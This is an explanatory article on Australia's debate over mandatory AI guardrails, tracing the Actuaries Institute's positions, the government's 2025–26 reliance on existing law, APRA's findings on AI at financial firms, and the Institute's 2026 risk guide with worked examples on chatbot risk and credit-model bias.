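| Generative AI used First Nations art without consent | Limited | Developers are often abroad, and few reviewers have the cultural expertise |
| Educational software was biased against some students | Modest | Testing could find many biases, but students can rarely opt out |

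These ratings are qualitative judgements. The Institute did not define "modest" or "limited" and did not estimate how often a guardrail would have worked. The department had chosen the five cases to illustrate what can go wrong with AI, so they are not a representative sample.

The Institute explained its view of each guardrail but not how it combined those views into an overall rating. The combination matters because several weak controls can be useful together, even when their failures overlap. If five controls each catch 20% of biased systems and fail independently, about 33% (0.8⁵) of those systems get past all five, so the controls together catch 67%. In practice they would catch less, because the same skewed data can mislead the developer, the tester and the reviewer.

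A regulator therefore should not drop a duty just because it gives only partial protection. The regulator needs to know how much harm the duty would prevent that the other duties would not, and what it would cost. Record-keeping would not have stopped police from arresting an innocent man after a false match, but it could help investigators find out why the match was wrong and whether there had been other false matches. The Institute's analysis did not include costs, so it cannot show that any guardrail costs more than it is worth.

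It is much better evidence for adding controls. A rule that police must not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match would address that case more directly than any of the ten guardrails. The Institute accepted part of this. It warned against reading its results too negatively, and concluded that some guardrails might not justify their cost in some situations and that the government should consider further controls.

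The department's proposal left more room for tailored controls than the Institute's criticism implies. Guardrail 2 would require each organisation to identify the risks of its own system and choose proportionate measures against them, which is close to using a taxonomy of risks and a menu of measures. But the organisation would choose the measures itself, and the other nine guardrails would still apply whether or not they were useful.

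The Institute was more sceptical about applying the guardrails to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, so no one could check each answer before it reached a user. Testing could not cover every possible use, and detailed records of conversations would conflict with users' privacy. Although the Institute generally opposed rules about particular technologies, it thought general-purpose AI might need its own guardrails, provided the government defined the term narrowly.

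### When a guardrail does harm

Two of the Institute's examples concern guardrails that could make things worse. One is the automatic braking that many cars now use to avoid collisions, which may act when the driver has lost consciousness. Under Guardrail 5, where human involvement in real time is impractical, developers should let a person review what the system did and "reverse a decision if necessary", but a crash can't be reversed. The Institute argued that the wording would therefore take a life-saving technology off the market, though it did not think the government wanted this. A court might well read "if necessary" more sensibly, but a manufacturer would still have to decide whether to rely on that.

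The other example is an instant insurance quote. Guardrail 6 could lead insurers to add a bland notice that AI helped set the price, much like the privacy warnings that spread across websites after the EU's data protection law. Such a notice would give customers no information they could use. In its 2022 guidance, the Human Rights Commission had made the more helpful suggestion that insurers explain why a premium is high and what might lower it.

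The Institute also asked whether people need to be told that AI sorted their spam or chose the advertisements on their social media feeds. These examples are weaker, because the main duties apply only to high-risk systems and general-purpose AI, and a spam filter is unlikely to be either. The Institute suggested exempting such uses, either through a list or on application.

### Two questions for practitioners

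The Institute asked the government to judge any version of the rules by whether practitioners can confidently and consistently tell if an AI system is high-risk and what they must do if it is. In *AI regulation in Australia*, an article for the business and policy organisation CEDA, Dolman and the Institute's chief executive, Elayne Grace, wrote of this test, "Currently, we could not."

The Institute proposed testing future drafts by asking practitioners to apply them to a range of hypothetical cases. This would be inexpensive and informative. For example, if 50 actuaries classified the same 20 systems and split evenly on eight, the department would know to study those eight.

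However, the Discrimination Acts might not have passed this test either. They depend on what is "reasonable", and in 2022 most of the Institute's members who answered its survey were worried about breaching them. The Institute responded by helping to write guidance, not by asking for different Acts. Failing the test may show only that the guardrails also needed guidance.

### One AI Act or many amended laws

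The Institute strongly opposed a single AI Act. It thought an Act would almost certainly create gaps, uncertainty and waste, which could be very costly, and that fixing these problems with exemptions would add more costs. It also feared that work on an Act would delay the guidance on existing laws that practitioners needed whatever the government decided.

The Institute was more comfortable with amending existing laws, as long as each regulator could adjust a guardrail that was excessive or too weak. It had no strong view on framework legislation. It thought a flexible framework could provide some consistency, but a prescriptive one would have the same faults as an AI Act.

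In November, the Actuaries Institute took the same line in a reply to the Treasury about consumer law, and supported that law's technology-neutral language.

Others wanted the single Act. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended it alongside a national plan for Australia's own AI capabilities. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence made it the first recommendation of its *Final report* (2024), published in November. The committee wanted to define high-risk uses by principles, with a list of examples, which could remove some of the uncertainty that troubled the Institute. But it wanted the list to include general-purpose models, such as large language models, without the narrower definition the Institute had asked for.

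The committee's chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* cited the Human Rights Law Centre, which favoured a law like the EU's because it makes developers and deployers document their systems. Two opposition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, took a position close to the Institute's in their *Dissenting report*, accepting an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not.

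Not all the regulators the Institute wanted to rely on shared its doubts. ASIC, the financial conduct regulator, supported ex ante guardrails for high-risk uses in its *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The OAIC also broadly supported the guardrails' content, but preferred framework legislation because a new AI regulator could duplicate the work of existing ones.

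The best argument for an AI Act concerns developers, and the Institute said little about it. An insurer that buys a pricing model from a software company may be unable to find out what data the company used to train it. The Discrimination Acts can make the insurer responsible for its prices, but they don't give it the information it needs to correct them. Guardrail 8 would require the developer to share that information. This was the only duty for which the Institute had found no human equivalent, and it may also be the hardest to impose by amending laws that regulate insurers and banks.

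A narrower law for developers might have met this need without a full AI Act, and the Institute's openness to special rules for GPAI was consistent with that approach. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the committee only on 1 April 2026, after it had decided to rely mainly on existing law.

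## 2025 and 2026: reliance on existing law and the Institute's guide for financial firms

The government moved away from mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic and social policy, had recommended a similar approach in an interim report that August. The report advised the government to pause all work on the guardrails and to introduce AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, according to *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Allens.

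The final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) went to the Treasurer on 10 December, eight days after the Plan. In it, the Commission welcomed the Plan's preference for existing, largely technology-neutral law. Dawson and Amir (2026), in a legal commentary also titled *Harnessing data and digital technology*, give 19 December as the report's release date.

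### Why the guardrails lost support

The Productivity Commission thought the ten duties worked well as voluntary advice, but it had three objections to making them compulsory. The department had not first checked which risks existing law covered. It had also proposed to treat every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could include everyday tools such as ChatGPT. Finally, the duties regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, so they would not directly prevent harm.

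The Institute wanted each agency to carry out a "gap analysis" instead. The agency would look at how people use AI in its field and assess how much risk this adds. It would then check whether existing rules, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement, cover that risk, and change the rules only if they do not. AI-specific law would remain an option where neither amended rules nor a new technology-neutral law would work.

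The Productivity Commission's evidence that poor regulation does economic harm came largely from the EU's data protection law. One study it cited found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market. That is a large effect, but it is the effect of a privacy law and is weak evidence of how much harm the guardrails would have caused or prevented. The Productivity Commission still found no international consensus for Australia to copy. Jurisdictions with 49% of the OECD's GDP had no AI-specific law, while those with 35% had passed broad ones.

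Critics worried about the delay. The Human Technology Institute wanted a quick gap analysis to run alongside work on the guardrails, and ADM+S argued that AI supply chains are too opaque for existing laws to work without an overarching one. The Productivity Commission replied that nobody could design guardrails to fit other laws before finding the gaps in those laws. This is reasonable if agencies finish their reviews quickly, but the Commission set no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". In December 2025 it knew of only three completed reviews, by the health department, the medicines regulator and the Treasury.

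It also gave an example of justified technology-specific regulation. Australia sets design rules for imported cars because the government decided that technology-neutral law could not deal adequately with dangerous defects. The Gradient Institute argued that advanced AI should be treated as an exception, partly because it is general-purpose. The car example supports that position, because an AI developer, like a carmaker, can correct a dangerous design before the public uses it.

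The Australian Government (2026) confirmed its direction in its March 2026 response to the Senate committee, saying established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It grouped the committee's recommendations by theme and did not mention the guardrails or say whether it accepted the first recommendation, which was for a single AI Act.

The guardrails remained as advice. The department had published a voluntary set in August 2024. It differed from the proposed mandatory set mainly in its tenth item, which asked organisations to consult the people affected instead of requiring certification. A shorter version with six practices, *Guidance for AI Adoption*, followed in October 2025.

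### The four recommendations after the Plan

Government policy came closest to the Institute's first recommendation, on outcomes. For example, a 2024 amendment to the Criminal Code covers sharing sexual images without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The government is also preparing a technology-neutral framework for automated decisions in its own services, in response to Robodebt.

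One exception is the government's promise to restrict access to "nudify" apps, which targets a particular kind of software. Another is in privacy law, which from 10 December 2026 will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. This requirement covers simple automation as well as AI, but it won't apply to a lender whose loan officers make every decision. The Institute had objected to this sort of difference between the treatment of automated and human decisions.

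The second recommendation, for a risk taxonomy and a menu of controls, had the least success. The government called its approach "practical and risk-based" but proposed neither. The Productivity Commission did sort the possible gaps in the law into four kinds:

- AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common
- a law covers the harm but may not apply when someone uses AI
- the law applies, but AI makes breaches much more likely
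- AI makes it hard to establish who is liable

This would help a lawyer identify where a rule is missing, but it would not help a regulator choose between measures such as a bias test and a limit on which records a chatbot can open.

The Institute got much of what it wanted from its third recommendation, which called for guidance before new law. The government now relies first on existing law, and agencies are supposed to review it. But the reviews have found problems that guidance cannot solve. The Treasury concluded that Parliament may need to amend the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law to clarify what each business in an AI supply chain must do.

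For the fourth, the government created an AI Safety Institute. It is an expert body without regulatory powers, as the actuaries had proposed, but its functions only partly match the ones they suggested.

| What the actuaries asked for | What the AI Safety Institute does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis for the taxonomy and menu | Monitors and tests frontier models for safety | Partial: no taxonomy or menu, and a focus on the most advanced models |
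| Expertise for primary regulators | Shares information with ministers and regulators to help laws keep up | Close, though the government does not mention help with drafting guidance |
| Horizon scanning | Monitors emerging capabilities and works with similar bodies abroad | Close |

The government gave it $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about $7.5 million a year, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $7.5 million would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Those 30 people would have to test the world's most advanced models and advise regulators in fields from medicine to finance.

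None of this shows that the Institute influenced the government. The Productivity Commission lists no numbered submission from the Institute, and the government did not mention the Institute in its response to the Senate. The Institute says the Human Rights Commission referred to its comments several times in a report on technology, but those comments dated from March 2020.

The same caution applies to a dialogue paper that the Institute published in May 2025, while the government was preparing its plan. In *Building Tomorrow*, Jon Shen (2025), an actuary at the insurer Suncorp, asked for more data centres, a sustainable energy supply for them, AI education for the whole population and guidance for organisations. The Plan later dealt with data centres and training, but many others had also wanted this. Shen wrote in his own name, so the paper does not state the Institute's policy. He cited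 a projection that Australia's shortage of AI specialists would grow from 19,000 in 2024 to 40,000 in 2027. The projection supports Dolman's argument for putting scarce experts in one central body.

### How existing financial rules have coped

Finance is a favourable test of relying on existing law because its regulators already had strong powers and technology-neutral rules. In late 2025 APRA examined the use of AI at a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees. All were adopting AI, and many were trying or introducing it for work such as sorting insurance claims and processing loan applications. In a letter to the industry on 30 April 2026, APRA (2026) reported that most firms recognised its existing standards applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice.

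APRA found that boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations, without examining risks such as unpredictable AI behaviour. Many firms had a policy against unapproved AI tools but no technical means of blocking them. Firms often tested a model only once, although its behaviour could change later. Some depended on one supplier for several uses, and few had tested a plan for replacing a critical supplier. Many internal auditors lacked the skills to assess AI. APRA did not publish how many firms it examined or how many had each problem.

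APRA told firms to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assign responsibility at every stage of a system's life, involve people in high-risk decisions, map their suppliers and monitor systems continuously. These expectations overlap heavily with the abandoned guardrails and, like the guardrails, mostly concern processes. But APRA did not ask firms to tell customers when AI informs a decision or to give them a way to challenge it, matters that fall mainly to ASIC.

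In an open letter of 8 May, ASIC warned that AI was making cyber attacks faster and more sophisticated, and urged firms to improve their defences, according to the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute's guide, *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026). ASIC had reviewed governance more broadly in 2024 at 23 financial services and credit licensees, and found that some were not ready for the challenges of using AI.

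APRA's findings support part of the case for guidance before new law. An AI Act would have given these firms new duties before they had properly carried out their existing ones. Guidance was also fairly quick. APRA took about half a year to go from its review to published expectations, while the government abandoned its guardrails 15 months after proposing them.

But the Institute had presented guidance mainly as a way to resolve uncertainty about what the law requires, and most of these firms already knew that the standards applied. They lacked skills and tools, and perhaps a reason to act quickly. APRA can give them that reason, and it threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement. A recruitment agency that screens résumés with AI has no comparable supervisor, so guidance may achieve much less there.

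Guidance can also become technology-specific while the law stays neutral. When APRA released the letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage. But *APRA's AI letter* (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary, described the letter as APRA's first published set of AI-specific expectations for boards and executives, and as neutral only in its language. Such guidance is easier to reconcile with the Institute's position than an AI Act would be, because the underlying duty to manage serious risks is the same for every technology.

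### The September 2026 guide and its survey

The Institute and the Human Technology Institute launched their guide on 1 September 2026. In its launch statement, the Actuaries Institute (2026) presented it as a way to close the gap between firms' use of AI and their management of the risks. Dolman was one of the actuaries who helped produce it. The Human Technology Institute (2025) had called for a "proactive regulatory response" a year earlier, so the partnership does not mean that both organisations think voluntary practice is enough.

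The guide draws on a survey of 419 directors, executives and other decision-makers from August 2025, of whom 27 worked mainly in financial services. Of those 27:

- 25 (93%) said their organisation used AI, and the other two planned to
- 12 (44%) reported risk assessments of its own uses of AI
- 8 (30%) said it put AI risks on its risk register
- 20 (74%) rated its management of AI risks as effective

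At least eight people therefore called their organisation's risk management effective without reporting any assessment of its own AI. This fits APRA's findings, but 27 is a small sample. The respondents came from survey panels and leaned towards larger organisations, so they were not a random selection. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share that assesses internal uses could plausibly be between about 28% and 63%. The question also asked which processes respondents were aware of, and a director may not know about every assessment. The two institutes treat the results as "directional intelligence", but the launch statement gives the percentages without the sample size.

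### Who is responsible, and for which risks

The guide's main principle on accountability is that whoever deploys an AI system should not be the only judge of its risks. The guide applies the "three lines of defence", a model that many financial firms already use. The business and technology teams run the system and manage its risks, a separate risk and compliance team challenges them, and internal auditors check that both are doing their jobs. A small firm may need only one person to run the system and another with enough independence to question it.

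The two institutes advise firms to treat AI as an amplifier of existing risks when classifying them. The compliance team would still handle discriminatory pricing, and the security team would still handle an attack on a chatbot, because those teams know the subject. Each team would also tag the risk as AI-related so that the board can see the total. The guide suggests eight overlapping categories: conduct and fairness, model performance, commercial strategy, data, cybersecurity, regulation, suppliers, and operations.

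### Putting numbers on a chatbot

The guide's method for quantifying risk comes from FAIR, a framework for estimating cyber risk. A firm identifies a threat, the weakness it could exploit, the event that would cause a loss, the range of possible losses, and the controls that would reduce their frequency or size.

In one example, a customer manipulates a chatbot into giving personal financial advice that the firm has no licence to give. The estimated chance of a harmful incident is 10–25% a quarter, at a cost of $500,000 to $5 million. Controls such as filtering the chatbot's answers reduce these estimates to 1–3% a quarter and $100,000 to $1 million.

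The two institutes do not calculate what the controls are worth, but their figures allow a rough estimate. On the least favourable assumptions, the expected loss falls from $200,000 a year (0.4 incidents at $500,000) to $120,000 (0.12 incidents at $1 million), so the controls save $80,000. On the most favourable, it falls from $5 million to $4,000. A set of controls that costs $500,000 a year could therefore save much more than it costs, or much less. The Institute's 2024 doubts about estimates of rare events apply here too, but the guide's ranges at least show the uncertainty, and a firm can still use them to compare one risk with another.

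### A credit model with correlated data

In another of the guide's examples, a credit model has no data on ethnicity but rejects more people from some ethnic groups, because employment history, postcode and property type act as proxies.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the model rejects 300 from group A and 180 from group B. The executive in charge of lending is accountable for the result, and the risk team must be able to challenge it. The problem belongs on the compliance team's register under conduct and fairness, with an AI tag. It is also a data risk, because the model may have learned from biased lending decisions in the past.

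The guide's controls for this case include tests for indirect discrimination, an independent fairness audit, a documented analysis of proxies, and conversations with rejected applicants. The lender might refit the model without postcode and property type and keep the total number of rejections the same. If the new model rejects 250 people from group A and 230 from group B, the gap has shrunk from 120 to 20. If the share of borrowers who default also stays at 3%, the two variables were widening the gap while barely improving the model's predictions, and the lender would struggle to defend their use as reasonable.

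If defaults rise to 4%, the choice is harder. On 1,520 approved loans, that is about 15 more defaults, or $300,000 if each costs $20,000. The lender then has evidence that the variables measure real risk, and must decide whether this justifies rejecting so many more people from group A. It also has to estimate the new default rate, because the new model approves some people the old one rejected, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

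Two of the guide's controls are hard to apply. The guide recommends tests across all protected attributes but does not explain how a lender with no record of ethnicity should run them. It also recommends a ban on attributes that serve as proxies. Taken literally, the ban could exclude income, which correlates with many protected attributes but is central to whether someone can repay a loan. The proxy analysis is more useful because it requires the lender to show what each variable contributes.

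The guide is more cautious about human review. It suggests involving a person in credit decisions above a set threshold and tracking how often reviewers overrule the model, since a review that never changes a decision is probably ineffective. Where volumes are too high to check each decision, it suggests that people instead oversee the tests and limits around the system. For instance, the most important control on a bank's AI agent that can move money is a separate check with fixed rules that the agent cannot override.

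### How much of the 2023 idea the guide carries out

The guide contains a taxonomy and a "menu" of controls. Firms choose controls for each use of AI by weighing the costs against the reduction in risk, much as Dolman had wanted regulators to do. An insurer with a pricing model and a chatbot could use this version of the 2023 method.

However, it measures risk from the firm's point of view, mainly counting fines, compensation, legal costs and lost business. If the lender thinks there is a 5% chance each year that someone will discover the bias, at a cost of $2 million, its expected loss is $100,000 a year. If discovery becomes less likely, the estimated loss falls, even though the model still rejects the same people. A regulator using the same menu could count the harm to the applicants.

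The guide also brings back risk tiers. Firms use an appendix to score each system from 1 to 4 on six scales, including data sensitivity and effect on people. The highest score puts the system in one of four tiers, each with preset duties. The tiers determine how closely the firm examines a system and who must approve it, but leave most controls to the firm. They are therefore less rigid than the department's 2023 draft, but they can be just as blunt. For example, the guide lists a tool for booking meeting rooms as needing little scrutiny. But if the firm uses that tool through a supplier's online interface, with no audit rights or notice of updates, it scores 4 for dependence on suppliers and needs the board's approval. The two institutes do tell firms to adjust the scales to their circumstances.

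Because the guide is voluntary, a firm may legally ignore it. A bank or insurer still has to satisfy APRA, which expects firms to use recognised control frameworks, including libraries of controls, and could ask why a firm had left out an obvious control. The taxonomy covers only risks that a financial firm would put on its own register. It omits the harms to society that the Institute listed in 2023, such as disinformation.
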